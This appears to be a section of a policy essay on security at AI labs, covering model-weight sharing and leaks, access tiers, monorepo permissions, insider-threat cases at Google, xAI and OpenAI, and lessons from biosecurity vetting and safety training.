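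Some academics would prefer a compromise in which a lab shares its model only with researchers it has vetted. Meta tried this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applicants case by case under a license that prohibited commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on a public message board, and copies spread faster than Meta could have them removed.

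The approval process established who the applicants were and what they wanted to study, but not how carefully they, their students and their system administrators could be expected to guard the weights. Every approved researcher received a complete copy. If a lab sends its weights to 1,000 researchers and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them, the probability of at least one leak is 63%. A license lets the lab sue the leaker if it can find out who that was, but the weights stay public.

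Meta released the next version of LLaMA openly a few months later, so the leak may have done it little harm. A lab that cannot risk a leak has to let outsiders study the model without giving them a copy. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, lists several ways to do this, including access that limits which of a model's abilities someone can use. Researchers who need to examine a model's inner workings could send their experiments to the lab's own machines and receive only the results. This takes up the lab's staff time and computing power, and the outside researchers lose some independence because the company could see what they are investigating.

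### What OpenAI's staff could read

The same arithmetic applies to employees. If each person with access to a file has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a leak, the probability of a leak is about 33% when all 400 employees can open the file and about 1% when 12 can. The real gain is smaller because a spy will target those 12, but a careless colleague or a stolen password elsewhere in the company no longer exposes the file.

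OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, called a monorepo, according to the Reuters investigation republished by AsiaOne. Engineers like monorepos because they can change several connected projects at once. But OpenAI's monorepo gave people broad access, including to sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, and staff had warned the company's leaders about this. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and in the chat program Slack.

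The size of the monorepo once gave it some protection, because an intruder could spend weeks finding anything useful in it. AI agents can now search it quickly, and the AI tools that employees use at work present the same problem. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer charged in October with bugging a conference room had used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia.

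A company cannot easily restrict who can read what within a monorepo. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that GitHub sets permissions for a whole repository, so anyone who can read one folder can read them all. A company can require approval before a change takes effect, but this does not limit what people see. That could be acceptable for the 400-person lab's training code, which many engineers may read but few may change without review. It would not keep those engineers from reading the handful of secret training methods.

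In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, used a flaw in OpenAI's public forum to get into an employee's account, and from there reached the monorepo, the company's main store of code, in less than 72 hours. They did not need a senior employee's account to do this. They proposed one harmless change to prove they had got in, stopped before reading any source code, and reported the problem. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later.

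OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights or critical details of its models. One of Reuters' sources confirmed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, so the reporting partly describes past practice. But OpenAI did not say that it keeps all of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, and outsiders cannot check what remains in the monorepo.

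### Separate stores and locked rooms

The most direct remedy is to move secret work to its own repository. A security specialist quoted by Plumb advises companies to do this when two pieces of code need different levels of trust. He also recommends giving each AI agent its own identity, the narrowest permissions possible, and credentials that soon expire. An agent that inherits an engineer's full access can read everything she can, including files she has forgotten she has access to. Company search tools need the same limits, or they will retrieve what the separate repository was meant to hide when someone types a question into a chat window.

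Companies have also begun to divide their buildings. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and puts public and private meeting rooms in areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, whereas few universities managed to apply their rules to professors. Walls keep colleagues from overhearing a conversation or reading a whiteboard, but they don't protect files that people can open from another building.

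### What secrecy costs

People who can't see one another's work can end up repeating it. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes how each company needs its own team for the same safety problem, while outside researchers have to guess what the companies already know. These researchers may repeat a finished study, or avoid an obvious question because they wrongly assume a lab is working on it. Two teams inside one company can make the same mistakes if they can't see each other's work.

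Secrecy also makes it harder to object. An engineer can't question a risky experiment she doesn't know about, and one who does know may be afraid to mention it. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI says the three violated its protocols. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they worked on safety and that their dismissal raised questions about oversight. Even if the breach was real, colleagues who can't learn what happened may decide that talking to outsiders about safety is dangerous. A lab can reduce that fear by naming in advance the people, both outside the project and outside the company, with whom staff may raise concerns that involve secrets.

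A former and a current employee disagree about how much OpenAI discourages publication. Steven Adler, who has left, told other researchers that he had met resistance when publishing work that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who was still there, said the company published most of its research on such risks, but added that he might find it easier than most colleagues to ignore resistance.

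Outside scrutiny may shrink further if companies stop releasing their best models. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and 20% expected public release. Those who thought internal use more likely tended to worry about oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a partial remedy. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to use it to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, though the agreement does not appear to cover methods for making models safer.

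Wasil and colleagues make the best case for caution despite these drawbacks. A lab can publish withheld work later but cannot take back what it has published, which favors waiting when reviewers are unsure. The argument is weaker for safety research, because another company may train a model with a flaw that the unpublished work would have helped it fix.

### The colloquium at Los Alamos

This argument arose in the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, wanted strict need-to-know access. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, thought scientists could not solve such a new problem in isolated pieces. They settled on strict control of the perimeter and much more freedom within it. The army fenced the site, censored mail and restricted travel, while scientists with the right badge could discuss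 one another's work and attend a weekly colloquium. Groves still considered the colloquium a security risk.

The physicist Richard Feynman later gave an example that supported Oppenheimer's view. He supervised young technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. Feynman recalled that after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they invented better methods, worked nights without supervision, and finished nine problems in three months, after previously taking nine months to finish three. Feynman may have exaggerated, and the group changed its procedures at the same time, so learning the purpose of the work may not account for the whole improvement.

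Groves's side can point to Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, but restricting the colloquium would have limited the damage he did without preventing it. Open discussion probably widened what he could report. He also worked on the bomb's design himself, so a strict need-to-know rule would still have left him with many of its most valuable secrets. David Greenglass, another Soviet source, was a machinist whose job did not give him access to the colloquium, and he passed on sketches of parts he had seen in the workshop.

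An AI lab cannot copy the Los Alamos compromise exactly, because its researchers go home at night, share houses with employees of rival companies, and can join a competitor next month. Since the lab is less able to keep information from leaving, it has to rely more on restricting what each employee can see. The technicians' story is still a reason for managers to explain what people's work is for, even when they can't show them every detail.

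### Keeping most work open

Tiers let a lab apply need-to-know access to a small part of its work. The 400-person lab might use three.

| Tier | Examples | Who can read it | When staff can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open inside | General tools, most safety research, most test methods | All employees | After a review lasting no more than a week |
| Project | Unreleased results, plans for the next model | The project's team, and others who give a reason | After a review that begins when the project does |
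| Closed | A handful of training methods, hazardous test questions | About a dozen named people for each item | On a set date, unless an executive renews the restriction in writing |

Closed papers need an expiry date because reviewers may lose their jobs for wrongly releasing a secret but rarely hear about a paper they wrongly withheld. Without a deadline, they will leave too much in the closed tier. The lab also has to give researchers some of the recognition they would have got for publishing. Wasil and colleagues propose private repositories that record when someone deposited a finding, which could let a researcher prove years later that she had it first. Meanwhile, the lab could count closed work toward promotion and have reviewers from the same tier judge it.

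When people gain access but never lose it, that is an early sign that the tiers are failing. For example, an engineer might join a closed project for a month, move to another team and keep the permission because nobody has a reason to remove it. After three years, she can open most of the company's secrets, though she needs almost none of them. Security staff can detect this by comparing the number of closed projects each person can open with the number they work on. If permissions expire every 90 days unless the project's leader renews them, forgotten access ends automatically.

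Sharing that moves to unofficial channels is harder to see. A former OpenAI employee told the essayist that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help labs in the same city learn from one another. Inside a company, managers should be suspicious of a busy project with an almost empty official repository. Its members may be working in private chats or personal documents because approval takes too long. The lab should therefore tell its staff how long access requests take. An engineer who has to wait a week for an answer, rather than an hour, will probably ask a friend for the file.

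Even well-maintained access tiers do not prevent a company from accidentally exposing information to the public. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. That spring an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a key to private and unreleased models in a public code repository. The key still worked almost two months after a security firm had warned the employee. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed draft announcements about an unreleased model through a misconfigured publishing system. Days later it accidentally included the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a public software release. Anthropic attributed both mistakes to human error.

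None of these incidents is known to have exposed a leading model's weights. Each began with someone who had legitimate access or with a system that was mistakenly public, so restricting which colleagues could read a file would not have prevented any of them. Labs need a separate check on anything that leaves the company, such as scanning each release for keys and source code and requiring a second person to approve it.

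## Vetting staff and guarding against insiders

Having a second person check each release may catch a secret key that an engineer included by mistake, but it won't stop an engineer from photographing her screen for a foreign government. Restricting access won't stop her either if she is one of the dozen people the lab has admitted to the project. The lab therefore has to decide whom to trust with access and how it would notice if it had chosen badly.

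### How biology came to check people

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris bought three vials of plague bacteria from a collection that supplies laboratories. Harris, an Ohio man, had trained in microbiology and had links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. No law prohibited him from owning the bacteria. The collection sold only to established laboratories, so Harris faxed it a false letterhead with his home address (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). The vials were already on their way when he phoned to complain about the delay, and his description of his experiments alarmed the staff. Police found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

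Morse helped lead the committee that designed the government's response. The 1996 law that followed covered only laboratories that shipped or received listed organisms. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax. The list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had neither sent nor received any since April 1997 had never had to register. Congress then extended the rules to possession and to individuals.

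Anyone who wants access to select agents must now pass a security risk assessment. The laboratory first decides that the person has a legitimate need to handle the material, then sends the government identifying details such as fingerprints. The FBI searches its records, and the agency that regulates the laboratory grants or denies access. The USA PATRIOT Act bars these people:

- anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
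- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- people in the United States illegally
- anyone whom a court or similar body has found mentally unfit, or who has been committed to a mental institution
- citizens of countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents
- anyone with a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces

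The government can also refuse anyone an agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, knowing involvement with a violent organization, or working for a foreign power. By the end of 2012, the system covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

The assessment is mostly a search of records, which can reveal a conviction but not a grudge or a secret second job. Nothing publicly known about the AI employees described below suggests that the assessment would have barred any of them.

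Some scientists also doubted that the rules would stop a trained microbiologist from isolating many of the same organisms from nature. AI labs have an advantage here, because trained models don't occur in nature. If a lab controls every copy of a model's weights, a thief can get them only by stealing one of those copies.

### The scientist in charge of the flask

Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, had worked at the Army's infectious-disease institute since 1980. He helped develop anthrax vaccines and looked after a flask of spores labeled RMR-1029. Scientists working for the FBI found four unusual genetic variants in the mailed anthrax and searched for them in about a thousand samples from other stocks. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced each one to Ivins's flask. Investigators also cited the late hours he had spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the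 mailings.

More than 100 people had access to spores from the flask, and the FBI says it ruled out the others. In 2011 a National Research Council committee that reviewed the science at the FBI's request concluded that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the mailed anthrax came from. Three years later the Government Accountability Office criticized how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have dried so many spores unnoticed. The Justice Department has stood by its conclusion, but the case never went to trial.

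The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another former Army scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the Attorney General publicly called a "person of interest". In 2008 the government agreed to a $5.8 million settlement with him, and prosecutors cleared him. An employer looking for an insider can ruin an innocent employee's career before it finds the right person, if it ever does.

Ivins's history is relevant to vetting even if he was innocent. A panel led by a psychiatrist examined his medical records after his death and reported in 2011 that he had serious psychological problems before the Army hired him, which would have disqualified him from a security clearance had officials known of them. The panel worked backward from the FBI's conclusion, and people who search a suspect's life that way usually find warnings. Still, the Army could have asked more questions when it hired him. He kept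 his access to anthrax for about six years after the attacks, while the new federal checks came into force.

### Local judgment or a national program

After Ivins's death, officials considered requiring a personnel reliability program at every select agent laboratory. The armed forces use such programs for staff who handle nuclear weapons. The programs combine background investigations with medical and psychological review, and supervisors keep watching for changes in behavior.

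In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a national vetting program. It found too little evidence that such programs stop malicious insiders to justify the burden on research. It preferred to make institutions responsible for hiring carefully and encouraging staff to raise concerns about colleagues. The board's scientist members had an interest in avoiding more paperwork, but their objection about the evidence was fair, because malicious insiders are so rare that a program could run for twenty years without anyone learning whether it works.

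The government compromised. In 2010 the president ordered agencies to identify the select agents that posed the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. These agents, now called Tier 1, include Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Under rules issued in 2012, laboratories that hold them must assess whether each person is suitable before granting access and continue the assessment afterwards, but they decide much of the method.

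Jonsson, Cole and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, describe how university containment laboratories vet staff and guard against insiders. They ask whether a new employee's probation is long enough to show if the person will follow rules. They also expect everyone with access to watch others for signs such as aggressiveness, depression, high stress or suspicious behavior. Many good doctoral students would show at least one of these signs in a bad year. A researcher who fears she could lose access if she is treated for depression has a reason to avoid a doctor. An AI lab that copies the practice should keep medical help separate from decisions about access wherever it can.

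#### When someone already trusted comes under suspicion

On January 25, 2026, officers at Detroit's airport detained a virologist from Rocky Mountain Laboratories, an NIH site in Montana, who was returning from Africa with a colleague. In June, prosecutors charged both scientists, Vincent Munster and Claude Kwe, with conspiring to smuggle monkeypox into the country and lying about it (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health*). The virus was deactivated, according to ABC News (*Scientists charged with bringing deactivated mpox virus into US, lying to authorities*, 2026). No court has ruled on the charges.

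A whistleblower alleges that the laboratory let the scientists move freely through its BSL-4 building the day after the airport stop and did not restrict their access until the Tuesday. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana repeated the claim in a letter asking the health department's inspector general to investigate. The letter appears in his office's *Sheehy Calls for HHS Investigation into Alleged Misconduct by Rocky Mountain Laboratories* (2026). By July the laboratory had suspended both men and barred them from its campus, one of its associate directors told a county health board, according to an article carried by the health magazine POZ.

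In October the inspector general announced a review of how NIH vets laboratory staff with access to high-risk pathogens. Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026) notes that the announcement mentions concern in Congress but doesn't say that Sheehy's letter prompted the review. If the whistleblower is right, the laboratory needed someone who could suspend access on a Sunday evening and a rule about when to do it, and better background checks at hiring would not have been enough. An AI lab needs both before its first case, along with a way to restore access quickly if the suspicion proves wrong.

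### Three cases at AI companies

The best-documented insider cases at AI companies involve people with ordinary engineering jobs. None is known to have taken the weights of a leading model.

| Employee | What he could reach | How the company found out | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers | It learned that he was presenting his own startup to investors in Beijing, then searched its logs | Convicted of stealing trade secrets, cleared of economic espionage; appealing |
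| Xuechen Li, xAI | Confidential files about the company's AI, according to xAI | It reviewed logs from its security software | Civil suit, filed in August 2025 |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | The company's offices and internal tools | Staff found a recorder behind a television, and cameras had filmed him nearby | Charged with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations; released on bond |

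Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence summarized in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. According to his indictment, he avoided detection by pasting text into a notes program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China.

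Google had a chance to catch Ding earlier. In early December 2023 it noticed another upload and questioned him. Ding said he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the older uploads about three weeks later, after it heard about his presentation in Beijing. By then he had downloaded the stolen material to his own computer and resigned. An investigator who finds one unexplained upload should search for earlier ones the same day.

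A jury convicted Ding of espionage and theft in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand, though he found the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still took more than a year and a half to notice, which suggests that it might never have caught a more capable thief. The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network while he appeals, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

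xAI accuses Li of copying files to a personal device in July 2025, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. By the company's account, he had recently sold millions of dollars of its stock, and he deleted logs to hide the copying. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. That was an interim order, and it did not establish that he stole anything. The alleged destination was an American competitor, so a program that looked only for foreign spies would have missed him.

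The most recent case began on September 30, 2026, when OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the room was often used to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. Alfozan, the engineer arrested in the case, was hired in July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges he used an internal tool, before the recorder appeared, to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. It further alleges that on October 5 he entered the room and looked behind the television,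 and that security staff found a second recorder in his unattended bag the same day.

Prosecutors later alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also cited frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and a judge ordered him held as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, 2026, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). In an interview, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). He has since left jail on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). The charge announced in October concerns eavesdropping, and prosecutors can prove it without showing that he worked for Saudi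 Arabia.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who concluded that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can access. Limits on access to files would not have protected this conversation. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's rule barred Alfozan from the meetings but did not stop him from entering the room where they were held.

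### What the labs do now

AI companies have started hiring former intelligence and counterintelligence officers. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, Constantin reports, and in August 2025 it made a 24-year FBI veteran its head of corporate security. Its board includes a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council. Anthropic says it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider risk.

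These recruits know how foreign services approach people. But they come from agencies whose employees accepted clearances and lie detector tests as a condition of the job. University researchers made no such agreement and may take such screening as an accusation. Before applicants accept an offer, a lab should tell them what it checks, what it monitors and who sees the results.

Anthropic also warned investors that people seek jobs there under false identities, and that governments or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Ordinary background checks are weak against false identities because the applicant may have stolen the name of a real person with a clean record. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. He turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity and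 an altered photograph. KnowBe4 caught him when its software detected malware loading on his new work laptop. A lab can make this kind of fraud harder by meeting every new employee in person, comparing the face with the identity document and the interview recording, and handing over the laptop itself.

Outsiders can't judge how well any of these programs work. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose that companies tell regulators how they vet people for high-risk jobs, how many staff they have flagged, and how many people hold each kind of access. Their proposal would keep this information confidential because a malicious insider could use the details. It also includes a count of employees who can use versions of a model without its usual safety filters. Those employees could do serious harm using the model without stealing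 anything, and a program that monitors only for copied files would not detect it.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees has five insider threats. Its screening system catches 90% of insider threats and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, the system will flag 4.5 insider threats and about 250 innocent people, so about 2% of the people it flags will be threats.

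The result surprises people because a 5% error rate sounds low. But the company has 999 innocent employees for every insider, so even 5% of the innocent far outnumber the insiders. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any AI lab, but changing them shows what matters most.

| Situation | People flagged | Insiders among them | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 254 | 4.5 | 1 in 56 |
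| The company has only one insider | 251 | 0.9 | 1 in 279 |
| The system wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 54 | 4.5 | 1 in 12 |
| The company screens only the 250 people who can reach its weights, two of whom are insiders | 14 | 1.8 | 1 in 8 |

Spies are likely to seek out jobs with access, and the last row is based on that assumption. Need-to-know access therefore also helps investigators, because it leaves them fewer innocent people to suspect.

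The National Research Council made a similar calculation in 2003, when the Energy Department asked it whether lie detectors could find spies at the nuclear weapons laboratories. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 loyal employees. A test set to flag fewer people would pass nearly all of the loyal employees, but also eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that the tests were too inaccurate for screening employees.

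A screen can still be useful. In the original example, a flag raises the chance that someone is an insider from one in 1,000 to one in 56, and a clean result lowers it to about one in 9,500. A one-in-56 chance is high enough to justify a quick look at someone's file transfers, but far too low to justify suspending them or telling their manager. An analyst could do the first review without seeing the employee's name. At 15 minutes each, 254 reviews would take about 64 hours. Most would probably find an ordinary explanation, such as a move to a new project, and the company should then delete the flag so that it does not affect later decisions about promoting the employee.

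### Suspicion by origin

Screening staff by nationality takes the least effort, and officials under pressure often turn to it. In a letter about Rocky Mountain Laboratories, Sheehy called for thorough vetting of scientists, "especially those with foreign connections". Prosecutors in that case identified the defendants as foreign nationals in their headline. According to KFF Health News' *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026), the administration has stepped up arrests and public condemnation of federal virus researchers.

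The largest recent test of this approach was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors increasingly pursued academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or grants rather than of stealing anything. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted, although many of the others were abroad or awaiting trial. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the department ended the initiative in February 2022, its national security chief said he had found no biased decisions but thought the program had fed a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

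The fear spread well beyond the defendants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the months before the initiative ended. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. The study also used addresses on published papers to show that departures sped up after 2018, but the pandemic and China's own recruitment probably contributed.

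Origin is also a poor way to find insiders. Suppose 1,500 of the 5,000 employees have ties to a country that spies on the company, and four of the five insiders are among them. A company that suspects all 1,500 will be right about one in 375, compared with one in 56 for the screening system. It will also miss the fifth insider. If Ivins was guilty, screening by origin would have missed him too, since he was an American from Ohio.

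The one good argument for closer scrutiny is that governments do pressure their own citizens abroad, often through relatives at home, and a lab that ignores this leaves those employees to face it alone. But an employee who is threatened this way is also the person best placed to warn the lab, and she is unlikely to do so if she expects the security team to treat her as a suspect. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential channel for staff who believe someone is targeting them. The lab could also provide a lawyer and promise that no one will lose their job just for reporting a threat.

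Access controls avoid much of the problem because they apply to everyone. Limiting a file to 12 people keeps out all other employees, wherever they were born. Rules about conduct can also apply to everyone. Ding was running a company in Shanghai while he worked at Google. If Google had required all staff to declare outside jobs and businesses, it would have had grounds to act as soon as it found out, regardless of his nationality.

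Equal rules can still produce unequal treatment if managers grant access more slowly to some groups, or if investigators look harder at alerts about them. The personnel department at the 400-person lab could check for this once a year. If employees with ties to China are a fifth of those with sensitive access but the subjects of most investigations that find nothing, the investigators are probably reacting to names and passports. No rule about who may have access will stop an insider whose job requires it, as Ivins's did. The lab's remaining protection against such a person is to limit what anyone can do alone, for example through two-person control.

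## Changing daily work through training and technical controls

Two-person control protects model weights only if the second person reads the request before approving it. Most security rules depend on similar small acts that busy people perform many times a day while thinking about something else. When people become careless about them, organizations usually require them to take training.

On the evidence, a lab should start with technical controls that work even when nobody is paying attention, because a tester can check directly whether they hold. Feedback to team leads comes next, because it has the best results of any attempt to change behavior described below, although those results come from factories. Supervised practice with a test of competence comes third, because it is plausible but unproven. Online courses come last, because researchers have tested them on thousands of people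 and found that they do little.

### A trial of phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analyzes a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Over eight monthly rounds in 2023, the center sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees, randomly divided into five groups. Employees who clicked the link saw only an error message if they were in the control group, and a training page if they were in one of the other four. The training page contained either written tips or an interactive exercise, and was either generic or about the email that had just fooled them.

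On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for differences such as which email people received, the researchers found that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%. In a trial this large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

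Suppose an attacker emails all 400 employees of the hypothetical lab, and 10% of them would click without training. Training with the same average effect would reduce the expected number of clicks from 40 to about 33, but one click may be enough for the attack to succeed.

More than half of the visits to the training page lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but employees who finished a page of tips did no better than those who abandoned it, which suggests that the exercise itself may have helped.

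The center also required an annual online security course, with videos and quizzes. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year. Nobody randomized the timing of the course, so this is weaker evidence than the trial. Ho and colleagues also cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organization, in which people who received training after clicking did worse than people who received none.

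### Changing what supervisors talk about

*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) explains why people skip precautions that protect them. The careful method is slower or less comfortable now, and it guards against an accident that probably would not have happened anyway. An engineer who uses an unapproved server gets her result this afternoon, but she sees no benefit from following the rule. Her team lead can give her an immediate reason to follow it by noticing what she does and reacting the same day.

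*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) tested whether giving supervisors feedback on how they talk to workers could improve safety climate. The experiment took place in the manufacturing division of a company that builds large metal structures, where 364 workers were divided into 26 teams. The researchers randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback and used the other 13 as a control group. Students phoned seven to nine workers from each team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor in their latest conversation. Each supervisor in the feedback group saw the average answers as a bar chart and set a goal for the next round. These supervisors each had two feedback sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart.

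Two outside consultants, who did not know which teams were in which group, inspected every team before and after. On a ten-point scale, scores rose from 6.0 to 7.8 where supervisors had received feedback and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 in the control group. Workers' reports of their own safe behavior improved in both groups, though more in the feedback group. Zohar and Polachek suspect that the project and its interviews were enough to influence the control group. In a study that relied on self-reports and had no control group, some of that change would have looked like an effect of the feedback.

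The trial was small, and the final measurements came only six to eight weeks after the feedback phase ended. One supervisor about to retire declined to take part, so the researchers swapped his team with one from the control group, a minor departure from random assignment. In an earlier trial by Zohar, with 18 teams in each group, feedback raised the share of conversations about safety from 9% to 58% and reduced minor injuries. At an oil refinery that Zohar and Luria studied without a comparable control group, the share kept rising for months after the feedback stopped. Zohar was involved in all of these studies. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, by Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, counts only a handful of studies of this kind by any researcher.

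None of these studies concerned security, but an AI lab could repeat the experiment with little effort. If the 400-person lab has 30 teams, it could give feedback to the leads of 15 chosen at random, then compare the number of unapproved copies that scans find in those teams and in the other 15. The lab should expect work to slow. At the metalworks, the importance that supervisors seemed to place on speed fell from 2.3 to 1.4 on a three-point scale. Some executives will not want team leads to give speed less priority before a model release, and it is better to learn of such objections before the trial begins.

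### What biologists learn in class and at the bench

In June 2008, researchers surveyed American biosafety professionals about how their institutions trained new laboratory workers. Nearly all the institutions required training for the scientists, staff and students who worked in containment laboratories. Three-quarters of respondents said a safety professional told each new worker how to report an incident. But only half of the institutions with BSL-2 laboratories, and 59% of those with BSL-3 laboratories, required training for custodians or maintenance workers. An AI lab could easily overlook contractors and the technicians at a rented data center in the same way.

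That survey recorded who received training, but little about what they did afterwards. *What Affects Researchers' Risk Perception in Academic Labs?* (Bechtold, 2018) reports that in the international survey of 2012, more than half of academic researchers underestimated their risk, and perceived risk did not differ between those who had taken safety training and those who had not. Researchers who saw more risk tended to behave more safely, so training that leaves perception unchanged misses one way of changing behavior. Such training might still make people more skilled, which a question about perceived risk would not detect.

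More favorable results often rest on weak evidence. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* reports that positive answers about safety practices rose from 50% before a course to 84% after it. The result includes only 81 of the 402 participants, who described their own practices.

How much training changes daily work depends largely on what an institution accepts as proof of it. Tennessee State University has offered an online biosafety module that trainees complete by answering 21 multiple-choice questions correctly and filling in a form. Jonsson and colleagues describe annual training for select agent laboratories, where staff also sign the laboratory manuals to confirm that they know the hazards. Correct answers and signatures show that someone has seen the information, but not that she can deal with a spill while wearing two pairs of gloves.

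Biologists require more training for the most dangerous work. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (Le Duc, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) describes a training framework that the directors of most North American BSL-4 laboratories agreed on. Trainees start with classroom theory. They then practice one-on-one inside the facility, learning to use the alarms, air hoses and protective suit, sometimes while the laboratory is shut for maintenance. Finally, they work with live pathogens under a mentor's supervision. This stage has no fixed length, and some people never get permission to work alone. Others may work alone only during normal hours. Some laboratories add a written or oral exam, but the director decides who may work alone, after consulting the mentor.

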